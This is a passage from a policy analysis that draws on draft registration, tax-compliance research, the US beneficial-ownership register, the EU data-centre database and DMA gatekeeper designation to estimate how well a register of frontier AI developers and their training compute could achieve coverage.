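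Requiring registration for a licence or a student grant seems to have done more to get people onto the draft list than a severe penalty that nobody enforces. This supports the proposals by Hadfield and colleagues to bar the use of unregistered models and by Belfield to link chip access to oversight, since both would make registration a condition of something developers need.

### Automatic draft registration and its status

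In December 2025 Congress made the Selective Service System responsible for registering men. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026) says it will draw on data from other federal agencies, match the records and set up a process for exceptions. Men will no longer have to register themselves but will have to supply information if the agency asks for it, according to Draft NOtices (2026), an anti-draft newsletter. The agency would be most likely to ask when federal records lack an address or contain conflicting ones.

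The Swedish register largely avoids problems with addresses, because Swedes must report their moves to the agency that keeps it. The American agency must also work out who is exempt. Federal rules forbid it to register anyone the law doesn't require to register, such as a foreign student on a valid visa, so it needs reliable data on immigration status as well as age and sex. Its plan names other agencies' ability to provide timely data as the main outside factor affecting it.

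Automatic draft registration in the US is due to take effect on 19 December 2026, but in early December the Selective Service System still had no published rules for it. The agency sent a proposed rule to the White House for review on 30 March, according to Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026). It withdrew the proposal on 23 July, according to Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (2026). The agency would have to resubmit any rule and then publish it for comment before the rule could become final. As of 27 November it had published no details of the programme, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026), a leaflet from COMD, a group that opposes the draft.

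Hasbrouck, a campaigner who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to draft registration, thinks the White House wanted to avoid drawing attention to the draft during an unpopular war with Iran. Neither the White House nor the agency had explained the withdrawal when he wrote. If the rules aren't ready in time, he expects the agency to miss the deadline unless Congress postpones or repeals the change. There is therefore no evidence yet of how far automatic entry will raise coverage above 78.7 percent.

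### Official registers of businesses

Governments also keep automatic registers of firms, mostly for statistics. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) maintains the Inter-Departmental Business Register. A firm joins it by registering for value added tax (VAT) or the PAYE payroll system. The tax authority, HMRC, passes the details to the ONS, which creates an entry without asking the firm. The ONS also links a company's tax records so that it counts a business with several payroll schemes only once.

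The register includes about 2.7 million businesses, roughly half of all private businesses in the UK by the government's estimates, but the ONS has said that these account for nearly 99 percent of economic activity. Most of the missing businesses are self-employed people and other very small firms that have no payroll and sell less than the VAT threshold, which has been £90,000 a year since April 2024. The US Census Bureau builds a similar register from federal tax records, including payroll returns.

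The firms that these registers miss are mostly too small to pay for a frontier training run. A more serious gap for an AI register is that they can miss a foreign developer with no staff or tax registration in the country, even if many people there use its models. A new company may also be missing until its first tax registration reaches the statisticians.

Business registers could help an authority find the address of a known developer, but they are much less useful for finding an unknown one. They classify each firm by its main activity, so an AI laboratory may appear under software or research alongside thousands of firms that have never trained a large model. Payroll and sales figures don't distinguish the laboratory from those firms either, because they don't show the number of operations in a training run. The ONS also collects these records under confidentiality rules that restrict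 their use for enforcement, so a regulator might need a new law, or direct access to the tax records, before it could use them to write to developers.

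## Tax returns: income that others report and income that only the filer knows

Most people have little reason to object when an employer enrols them in a pension or a state adds them to its voter roll. Taxpayers often have a reason to hide income, because they keep the tax on whatever they leave off a return without being caught. Even so, they declare nearly all the income that an employer or bank has already reported to the tax authority, but much less of the income that only they know about.

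### Random audits in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. Inspectors thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Because the inspectors did not pick people who looked suspicious, the audits show how much ordinary filers evade.

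The inspectors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, and substantial evasion on income that only the filer had declared. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income afterwards, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, because there was hardly anything to correct.

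This suggests that Danes pay tax on their wages largely because they can't hide them. The experiment doesn't quite prove it, because it assigned audits and letters at random but not third-party reporting. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, and a business profit is harder to work out than a salary, so some wrong returns are probably mistakes. But inspectors can miss cash income that left no record, so the true gap may be wider than the one they found.

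Danish returns also have a default, because the government fills in earnings from what employers have reported. A Dane who does nothing declares the right wage, and one who wants to hide it must change a figure that the tax authority already has. Inertia may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not much, because American employees enter their wages themselves and are almost as accurate.

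### American figures by visibility

*Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), groups income by how much of it third parties report. Filers misreport 1 percent of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. They misreport 6 percent of income that the payer reports without withholding, such as interest, dividends and pensions. They misreport 55 percent of income with little or no third-party reporting, such as rents and sole proprietors' profits. That last group accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in individual income tax that the IRS expected people to under-report for 2022, while wages account for $9 billion.

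The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the dollar totals assume that people have behaved the same way since. These are still the latest figures available. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025 but had not done so by September 2026, according to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026).

An unregistered AI developer most resembles a person who files no tax return. People who filed late or not at all accounted for a projected $63 billion, or 9 percent, of the tax that people and companies failed to pay on time for 2022. Returns that were filed on time but understated the tax accounted for 77 percent. Taxpayers already known to the IRS therefore owe most of the missing money. A register of training runs could have a similar problem if every developer were on it but some underreported their compute.

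The split is in dollars, so it doesn't show how many people don't file. The IRS also has no reliable estimate for corporations that file nothing, which would be the closest comparison. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson suggests that targeted reminders may bring in people who don't file, while understated income may call for more third-party reporting, clearer rules or selective audits. Johnson was the IRS's chief data and analytics officer when it made the projections.

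### Why large employers seldom hide pay

An employer could defeat third-party reporting by agreeing with its staff to report lower wages and share the tax they save. Fines for evasion are usually modest and audits are rare, so one might expect more employers to do this. In *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) explain why more don't, using a model in which the fraud is unsafe because too many people know about it.

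The model in Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) starts with a firm whose employees can make a binding promise never to reveal tax fraud. The model assumes that the government can't detect the fraud unless an insider reveals it, so the firm and its staff report no wages, pay no tax and divide the saving. Real firms can't enforce such a promise. They also need accurate books to run a complex business, and any of the many employees who use those books can show the government the true figures.

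Suppose that each of *N* employees has a small chance, ε, of revealing the true books, perhaps through a mistake, a quarrel or a bad conscience. The chance that nobody does is (1 − ε)^*N*, which shrinks as the firm grows. If the government finds out, it collects the evaded tax plus a fine of θ times that tax. Evading a dollar of tax therefore saves a dollar, but costs 1 + θ dollars if anyone talks. It stops paying once

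(1 − ε)^*N* ≤ θ / (1 + θ).

If the fine is half the evaded tax and each employee has a 1 percent chance of revealing the fraud, evasion becomes unprofitable once a firm has 110 employees. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 1,100. The model does not rely on routine audits, so it can explain high compliance in countries that carry out few of them.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez get a similar result for a firm where nobody slips up but the government pays informers. An informer receives a share, δ, of everything the government recovers, but gives up the gain from his or her own part of the fraud. An employee is better off staying silent only if that part is at least δ of the total. The parts must add up to the whole, so in a firm with more than 1/δ employees, at least one person gains by informing. They put rewards in the US scheme at 15 to 30 percent for large cases. At 15 percent,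 seven employees would be enough. They acknowledge that the number is higher in practice, because informers may lose their jobs and fall out with colleagues.

In random audits of Danish firms, detected evasion fell steeply as the number of employees rose, which fits the model. Firms with no employees had a detected evasion rate of 4.7 percent, and the true rate is probably much higher. The link with firm size is only a correlation, and large firms differ from small ones in other ways, such as how much cash they handle.

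The risk of being reported deters fraud less when few people know about it. If only participants can report the fraud, a firm can limit it to a few people with the most tax to save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez think illegal tax shelters at large companies work this way, since the savings are large and only a few key accountants understand the arrangement.

### Could a large AI developer keep a training run quiet?

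A frontier developer resembles the large employer. Many of its staff are likely to know when it trains a major new model, and the run leaves logs, chip invoices and accounts that the company needs for its own work. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue that a company raising money from many outside investors and lenders can't easily keep a false set of books, and frontier developers have to raise a lot of money. If 500 people know about a run and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99 percent.

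A company can hide the size of a training run more easily than its existence. An engineer may know that the company has trained a large model without knowing whether it took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26. If only ten people know the total, and each has the same 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it leaks is about 10 percent. The legal duty depends on that total, so this case is closer to the tax shelter than to the payroll.

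An undercount of compute can also be harder to prove than a false wage report. A payslip shows what the firm paid, but an employee who thinks the company should have counted the compute it used to make synthetic data may be able to offer only their own interpretation of the law.

Under an income tax, each employee's return must also match what the employer reported, and a mismatch can trigger an audit. Staff at an AI developer file nothing with a register, so one of them would have to choose to report an unregistered training run. A register recovers no unpaid tax that could fund rewards for informers, although a government could give them part of any fine. Employees who own shares in the company might lose money by reporting it. Some may do so anyway because they worry about what the AI could do, and the economic model allows for moral rewards of this kind.

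It may be that few people report anything. Whistleblowers prompted hardly any of the Pensions Regulator's first enforcement actions. The threat of a report could still be useful, because in the model a firm that fears a report complies before anyone makes one. But it would be risky for a registry to rely on informers as its main source.

The model gives good reason to think that a large developer couldn't hide a frontier run for long from a government that asked about it, but much less reason to expect an accurate compute figure. The protection also depends on how many people know about the run, not how many chips it uses, so there is little protection against a company with a small staff and a lot of rented computing power.

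### Ecuador's letters to firms

Third-party reports may cover only part of what an authority needs to know. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to use information about firms' sales. To deduct purchases from value added tax, firms had to list what they had bought from each supplier. The authority could add up these lists to estimate a supplier's revenue without asking the supplier. It also used data on card sales, exports and bank interest.

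The authority had hardly used this information before 2011. Among about 88,500 firms, 24 percent of filings declared less revenue than third parties had reported. Their records missed some sales, so the true share of filings that understated revenue was probably higher.

In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority emailed nearly 8,000 firms that it had found more revenue than they had declared for 2008, 2009 or 2010, and asked them to file a corrected return within ten business days. Only 10 to 20 percent did. Some emails never reached the right person, but most of the firms simply didn't comply, and legal constraints limited the authority's power to prosecute them. Even good records had little effect in Ecuador without a threat like the daily fines that British employers face.

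Firms that replied corrected their returns for the revenue the authority could see. The notices for 2009 and 2010 gave the authority's figure for the firm's revenue, and 36 percent of the firms that amended their returns after such a notice declared exactly that amount. Firms that changed their revenue raised it by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. After the notices for 2008, which said only that there was a discrepancy, they raised it by 36 cents. The authority didn't assign the two kinds of notice at random, but the difference is large and suggests that many firms declared only part of their missing revenue when they didn't know how much the authority knew.

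The firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they declared. The tax was on profit, so the authority collected very little more. In the sample notice that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce, the taxpayer had declared revenue of $190,500 and the authority had found $255,300, a gap of $64,800. At the average rates, a firm in that position would declare about $60,300 more in revenue and $57,900 more in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by about $2,400.

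Some of those costs may have been real. A firm that wants to look small has a reason to leave out both sales and purchases, and 26 percent of all filings reported costs below what suppliers' records showed. But Carrillo and colleagues think honest correction can't explain most of the pattern, because the offset was about the same for small and large discrepancies, and firms tended to raise costs that are hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

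The same thing can happen in a rich country with a stronger tax authority. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) cites research by Slemrod and colleagues, who found that when the United States introduced third-party reporting of card sales, small businesses raised their declared expenses and left their taxable income essentially unchanged. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to raise much more tax in low-income economies, but they think it could become useful as it covers more transactions and authorities get better at checking the rest.

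For a register of training runs, rented chip time would correspond to revenue, because a cloud company could report it, and the developer's use of the chips would correspond to costs. A developer also uses chips to run finished models for customers and to do small experiments, and outside records may not separate these from a large training run. If the authority knows only the total chip time, it depends on the developer to say how much counts towards the threshold.

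This matters less for entering a firm on the register than for deciding whether it belongs there. A firm entered because it rents enough chips to pass the threshold could use its right of rebuttal to explain what it did with them. Ecuador's experience suggests that firms would often explain away just enough chip use to remove the duty, relying on whatever the authority found hardest to check. A rebuttal should therefore require evidence, such as records the developer made during the run, and the authority would need staff able to examine it.

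### Firms just below a size threshold

Some firms avoid closer supervision by staying below the size at which it begins. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied this in Spain, where a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below the threshold face the same tax rates and reporting rules, but those above it face more auditors per firm, so any clustering of firms just below €6 million is probably a response to supervision.

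The researchers used accounts for 1995 to 2007 that cover more than 80 percent of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They compared the number of firms at each level of revenue with the smooth curve they would expect without the €6 million line. More firms than expected reported revenue just below it. In the working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that firms lowered their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, about 1.6 percent. Some firms that would have liked to stay below the line found it too costly to adjust. Those that did adjust lowered their reported revenue by an average of €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 percent.

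A firm can get below the line by selling less or by reporting less than it sells. If the Spanish firms had only been selling less, the shares of revenue spent on materials and on wages should both have jumped from just below the line to just above it. The wage share did jump, but the materials share fell sharply. The researchers conclude that a real cut in production can't explain this by itself, so at least some firms were misreporting.

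The response was larger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale, than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales to businesses leave records with the buyer, which extra auditors can check. Good third-party records made supervision more effective, which gave firms more reason to avoid it. Giving a government detailed records of chip use might similarly lead more developers to stop just short of the threshold.

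Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez relate their result to other research on thresholds, including studies of how firms evade or avoid value added tax around the turnover at which it starts to apply, and of regulations that give firms an incentive to remain inefficiently small. The collusion model similarly predicts that some firms will stay below the number of employees at which hiding pay becomes impossible.

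Reported compute totals should therefore cluster just below any numerical threshold for training runs. Some developers would train with less compute, while others would choose a counting method that gives a lower total. The incentive to stay below the threshold may be stronger than in Spain, because crossing a compute threshold can bring new legal duties as well as closer inspection.

The cluster would probably include few of the largest developers. The Spanish firms that responded lowered their reported revenue by less than a tenth, but a company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut it by four-fifths to get below 10^26. If planned runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27, only about 2 percent would fall between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26. A Spanish firm could also report lower sales without selling less, while a developer that actually trains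 with less compute may end up with a worse model.

The response could be larger than this for compute, partly because people disagree about whether to count post-training and synthetic data, and that choice can change a total by much more than a tenth. Better algorithms also make it easier each year to stay below a fixed threshold. Many capable models already fall below 10^26 operations, but this alone isn't evidence of avoidance, since a developer may have chosen a smaller run to save money. The Spanish researchers could distinguish avoidance from other reasons for staying below a threshold because they had thousands of firms to compare. A regulator with a few dozen models could not draw a reliable curve and would have to examine individual cases.

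Automatic inclusion can correct a total that a developer has underreported, if the authority has good enough records. It can't add a developer that has actually stayed below the threshold, because that developer doesn't belong on the register. If officials asked for a short notice at a lower level, such as half the threshold, they would at least see who is close to the threshold. Some developers would then stay just below the lower level, but they would have to give up more compute to do so.

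## Two registers that firms had to fill in themselves

Nearly all British employers met their pension duties, but the regulator had a list of them, wrote to each one and fined those that ignored it. Many duties to apply start without any of these measures, including those for the US register of company owners and the EU database of data centres. About a year after reporting began, the register and the database each had fewer than half the entries officials had expected. Neither figure is a precise measure of compliance, because a court suspended the American duty just before the main deadline and nobody knows how many data centres Europe has.

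### The US register of company owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop people from hiding behind companies to launder money, evade tax or finance terrorism. Companies had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who their "beneficial owners" were, meaning the people who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. For each owner, they had to give a name, date of birth and address, and the number and an image of an identity document.

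The duty covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities that had registered with a state or tribal office, including foreign companies registered to do business in the US. The Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026) lists banks, insurers and tax-exempt organisations among the 23 exempt types of entity. Covered entities that wilfully failed to report risked civil penalties, a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

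FinCEN began accepting reports on 1 January 2024. Companies formed during 2024 had 90 days to file, while older ones had until 1 January 2025. The federal government expected about 32.6 million businesses to file by then, as NBC San Diego reported.

Firms were slow to file. In early November 2024 FinCEN had about 6.5 million reports, a fifth of the expected total. A FinCEN official said that the number of reports was following the number of new businesses, which had tighter deadlines, more closely than the number of older ones (Sibayan, 2024, *FinCEN Official Provides BOI Update in AICPA Town Hall*). By 1 December FinCEN had about 9.5 million reports, or 29 percent, and was receiving another million each week, according to PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports*.

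### Court orders and the end of the domestic duty

On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas suspended the duty nationwide. An appeals court restored it on 23 December, and FinCEN moved the main deadline to 13 January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Extends Deadlines for Beneficial Ownership Information Reports*. The injunction was soon back in force, and the Supreme Court lifted it on 23 January, but a second injunction kept the duty suspended until 17 February. FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March, Pinner (2025) reported in *FinCEN Sets March Deadline For Corporate Transparency Act*.

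On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not fine domestic companies or their owners, and on 26 March FinCEN exempted them. Domestic companies formed before 2024 therefore never faced a deadline that the government was both able and willing to enforce.

By 16 January 2025 FinCEN had received more than 14.5 million reports, according to CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025). That is about 44 percent of 32.6 million, a total that covers only companies that existed at the start of 2024. The real share was probably lower, because FinCEN also expected about 5 million filings a year from new companies, according to the press release *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Injunction Lifted* (2024). Adding one year of those filings to the total would bring the share down to 39 percent. By the end of 2025 FinCEN had received more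 than 16 million reports, though some may correct or update earlier ones.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and said it would delete the data US persons had already reported. FinCEN estimates that the duty now covers 28,000 foreign companies, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons* (2026). That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the number Congress intended to cover. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting the data, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). US companies remain exempt while the case continues.

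Foreign companies give a slightly better test, because their deadline of 25 April 2025 stood. They had filed about 15,000 reports by the end of that year, which is 54 percent of FinCEN's estimate of 28,000. Coverage at the end of 2025 could have been higher, because the estimate came out eight months later and may include companies that registered in the meantime.

### Why American companies were missing

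Many companies hadn't filed by November 2024 because they still had nearly two months left. The totals are otherwise little help in explaining why a company was missing.

People were certainly confused about the duty. FinCEN's contact centre had opened more than 355,000 enquiries by the end of 2025, and its list of frequently asked questions grew to more than 120. Treasury OIG received complaints from people who couldn't tell whether their companies had to report. FinCEN explained its rules but wouldn't decide individual cases, leaving that to the company and its advisers. All these people had heard of the duty, so their questions can't show how many owners hadn't.

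Fraud may have made it harder to inform owners. Thirteen complaints concerned apparently fraudulent requests for money or information, and twelve of those seemed to come from one scheme that used a fake government organisation or official-looking forms. An owner who had heard about such letters might well throw away a real one.

The effect of legal uncertainty is easier to see, because the court orders have dates. Companies filed nearly 4.5 million reports between 3 December and 16 January, although filing was voluntary for most of that time. CFO Brew's figures work out to about 860,000 reports a week up to New Year's Day and about 400,000 a week in the first half of January. Perhaps many companies had already paid an accountant or expected the duty to return. But they had been filing a million reports a week just before the injunction, and one would expect that number to rise as a deadline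 approached. The injunction probably prevented a last-minute rush, but we can't tell how big it would have been without an uninterrupted deadline for comparison.

The available evidence doesn't show whether the penalties were too small. A $10,000 fine is a lot for a small shop, but companies formed before 2024 could not incur one until 2025, and by March of that year the Treasury had given up on fining domestic companies. Companies formed in early 2024 faced deadlines that year. Their filing rate would be the best evidence, but the published totals combine them with older companies.

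Deliberate avoidance is the hardest cause to measure, because a company set up to launder money and a bakery whose owner has never heard of FinCEN are both missing from the register. To tell them apart, officials would have to investigate a random sample of companies that hadn't filed, much as the Danish tax authority audited a random sample of taxpayers. They could have drawn that sample from state records, since every company required to file had registered with a state or tribal office. FinCEN considered a closer link with those offices, in which companies would report their owners in an annual filing, but decided that data from so many authorities would be inconsistent and hard to process.

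### The EU's data-centre database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in September 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. They must give the site's name, owner and location, and figures such as its floor area, energy and water use, and how much waste heat it reuses. They send these to a national scheme if there is one, and otherwise straight to a European database. The first deadline for the database was 15 September 2024, and later ones fall on 15 May each year.

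In the first round, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres reported, or 35 percent. These figures include late entries up to June 2025 and come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes. Coverage varied greatly between countries. Six had no usable reports, and five had only one or two.

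| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35 percent figure is rough because no member state could tell the researchers how many data centres it had. They started instead with numbers from Data Center Map, a commercial website that operators join voluntarily, and adjusted them with help from trade associations and others in the industry. The site mainly lists companies that sell data-centre services, so it can miss server rooms that banks or hospitals run for themselves. That would make true coverage lower than 35 percent.

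Other problems with the estimate work in the opposite direction. The researchers couldn't find out how many of the 2,199 were above 500 kilowatts, and smaller sites mostly had no duty to report. The count of reports may also include smaller sites, since only 608 of the 770 were clearly above the threshold. For Germany, the study also quotes a count of 529 data centres from Cloudscene, another commercial website. Using that count would reduce German coverage from 73 to 63 percent.

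Some of the small sites had to report under national law because Germany's threshold is 300 kilowatts. But 44 data centres of 100 to 500 kilowatts in other countries also reported, and most of them probably didn't have to. A register that relies on applications can evidently attract some entries that don't belong on it, although it is easier to correct an operator that reports by mistake than one that fails to report.

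The Netherlands gives the best view of later rounds because it has published its data more openly than any other member state. In the second round, 104 Dutch data centres reported, 24 more than in the first, according to *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) by Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres. Uptime compared this with three estimates of the Dutch total, which ranged from 184 to 289, so coverage was between 36 and 57 percent. A year later the official list again had 104 entries, while the Dutch trade association counted 186 commercial data centres, according to Gore-Langton's *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (2026). The association's figure leaves out centres that companies run for their own use.

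### Why data centres were missing

Governments were responsible for some of the gap in the EU. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it. Operators also had technical trouble, especially when uploading many sites at once. The European duty was the same everywhere, so the difference between 73 percent in Germany and 7 percent in Sweden suggests that national law and administration matter a great deal. The difference doesn't show which aspect of them matters most, because each country implements a directive through its own law, and penalties may vary as well as paperwork.

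Ireland is the clearest case of legal uncertainty. In early 2025 its government was still writing the directive's reporting duty into Irish law, but a separate EU regulation already required operators to report, according to gov.ie's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* (2025). An operator could have known that the Irish law was unfinished without knowing about the regulation. But without knowing what the other Irish operators thought, we can't separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of the problems with the Irish collection system.

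Another explanation concerns colocation operators, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The European Commission's study suggests that some of them didn't report because the figures belonged to their customers and were often covered by confidentiality clauses. That justifies leaving some fields blank but not failing to report at all, since an operator can give its own name and address without asking a customer.

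Fear of publication seems to have become more important over time. The EU regulation promises to keep each site's data confidential, but the Netherlands passed a law to release it and posted all the 2024 forms online (Uptime Institute, 2025). Worries about confidentiality then compromised the second round of reporting, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). Most governments have been more protective of the data. Journalists requested it in all 27 member states, and most of their requests failed, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026). They have filed a complaint under a treaty on access to environmental information.

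Operators may also have wanted to avoid regulation. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centres, and it plans to propose minimum performance standards in 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The owner of an inefficient site has a reason to withhold figures that could lead to a bad rating, but the missing entries don't show how many operators withheld them for this reason.

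Ignorance of the reporting requirement is less likely here than among small American companies, because a 500-kilowatt data centre is a substantial business. It could still explain some missing reports from hospitals, banks and other firms that don't think of themselves as data-centre operators. The researchers expected missing reports from smaller in-house sites near the threshold.

### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

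A government that wants to register frontier AI developers is dealing with dozens of companies at most, and the largest have legal departments. Officials could telephone all the known ones in a week. New York's filing duty for frontier developers, for example, covers so few companies that officials could check the best-known names by hand. The American totals are weak evidence about such companies, because most of the missing businesses were small and the main deadline never took effect.

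The European case is harder to dismiss. It involved about 2,200 sites rather than 32 million companies, and the industry includes firms as large as Microsoft and Google. However, the database counts sites, and a single operator may have failed to upload many of them, so coverage of operators could be better than 35 percent. More than 80 large operators, with 90 percent of Europe's data-centre capacity, have also joined the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a voluntary industry scheme with its own environmental targets. Members get a say in those targets and some good publicity, which a government register may not offer.

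Large data centres don't always have full entries either. In the second Dutch round, operators left out energy use for 27 percent of the listed data centres, which had 48 percent of the reported floor space. These were on average about two and a half times as large as the data centres with energy figures. Their operators knew about the duty, because they had filed, and a company that pays for electricity should know roughly how much it uses. They are therefore more likely to have chosen to omit the figures than to have been unaware of the duty or the numbers. Some of the omissions may be lawful, since the directive lets operators keep trade secrets out of what they publish. In the first round, only about 3 percent of reporting data centres across the EU had no valid figure for total energy use. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the difference would fit with operators becoming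 more guarded once they saw Dutch forms online.

A frontier developer might similarly register its name and then argue that its compute total is a trade secret. Officials need that total to check who is above the threshold. A developer with a legal department is less likely to miss a deadline, but it can also prepare such an argument more easily.

Lawyers can also challenge the duty itself. Two lawsuits suspended the American register for about 32 million companies, most of which were not involved in either case. An AI developer could afford such a lawsuit much more easily than a small business could, and might have more to gain from it.

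A third to a half is a reasonable first guess at coverage for a new duty on firms in general, with no list of the firms it covers and little enforcement. A register of frontier developers should cover a much larger share of the companies that are already in the news. The guess of a third to a half is more relevant to a little-known developer that has just crossed the threshold, or a foreign one that isn't sure the law applies to it. If four out of 20 developers were like this, a register could include every well-known developer and still miss two or three of the companies officials knew least about.

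## Large online platforms: designation by size under EU law

American companies and European data centres that ignored their duty to file usually stayed off the register. Two EU laws on online platforms make that harder, because the European Commission can list a firm that hasn't come forward. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers firms that other businesses depend on to reach customers, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms and search engines with very large audiences. Both laws select firms by size, and the firms have good lawyers and strong reasons to stay off the lists. No existing scheme is a closer precedent for listing large AI developers without their consent.

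### How the Digital Markets Act lists a firm

A firm on the DMA's list is called a gatekeeper and faces restrictions on what it can do. For example, it may not combine a person's data from different services without their consent.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three conditions. The firm must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position or be about to gain one. Lawyers could argue about any of these for years, so the Act attaches numbers to each and presumes that a firm with those numbers meets the condition:

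- For impact, the firm needs EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- For the gateway condition, the service needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- For an entrenched position, the service must have had that many users in each of the last three years.

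Only certain kinds of service count, among them search engines, social networks, browsers, operating systems and messaging apps.

A firm that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission and provide the figures, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. If the firm doesn't notify, the Commission can demand the figures, and if they don't arrive by the deadline, it can designate the firm using the information it has. It can also fine a firm up to 1 percent of worldwide turnover for failing to notify. The maximum fine therefore grows with the firm, while the Pensions Regulator's daily fine stops rising once an employer has 500 staff. The DMA thus imposes a duty to apply and uses automatic inclusion as a fallback for firms that don't.

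A firm can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its service is an exception. It must send these arguments with its notification, so a firm that never notifies may lose its best chance to make them. The Commission can reject weak arguments within the same 45 days. Stronger arguments lead to a market investigation, for which the Commission has a further five months, according to the *Note on Designation of Gatekeepers* (2022) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

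The Commission can also designate a firm below the thresholds, after an investigation of up to 12 months into matters such as how hard it is for users to switch. Once the Commission has listed a service, the firm has six months to comply. The Commission must review each gatekeeper at least every three years and look for new ones every year.

### The first gatekeepers and the services that escaped

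Seven firms notified the Commission by the first deadline, 3 July 2023, according to *Into the Final Stretch* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In September the Commission designated six of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for a total of 22 services. It did not designate the seventh, Samsung.

All six gatekeepers had notified, so the Commission didn't need its power to list a firm that failed to notify. That power may have worked as a threat, or firms this famous may have notified anyway because they couldn't expect to go unnoticed. Coverage seems to have been far better than the third to a half that the American and data-centre registers achieved. Few firms are worth €75 billion and have a service with 45 million European users, and no obvious candidate was missing.

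Seven of the 29 services that met the thresholds in the first round, or about a quarter, avoided designation through rebuttal, which is more than one might expect from a law that calls such cases exceptions. The Commission accepted the arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser straight away. It opened investigations into Microsoft's arguments for its Edge browser, Bing search engine and advertising service, and into Apple's arguments for iMessage. In February 2024 it decided not to designate any of these four. The seven services may not have belonged on the list, but the high success rate also gives other firms a reason to try rebuttal.

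Edge had enough users, but the Commission accepted that it wasn't an important gateway. Opera, a rival browser maker, went to court to have it listed, arguing that people on Windows must go through Edge to download any other browser (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, rejected the challenge on 2 September 2026. The case suggests that competitors may watch a list closely. Rival AI developers might likewise tell an authority about a firm missing from its register, since they would not want to carry duties that the missing firm avoided.

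The Commission also designated Apple's iPad operating system under the gatekeeper rules in April 2024, although it didn't meet the numerical thresholds. It added the travel site Booking.com in May. A similar power to designate below the threshold would help an AI register as its thresholds age, because officials could add a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They would have to investigate each such model, though, and its developer would have good grounds to contest the decision.

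### Published user counts under the Digital Services Act

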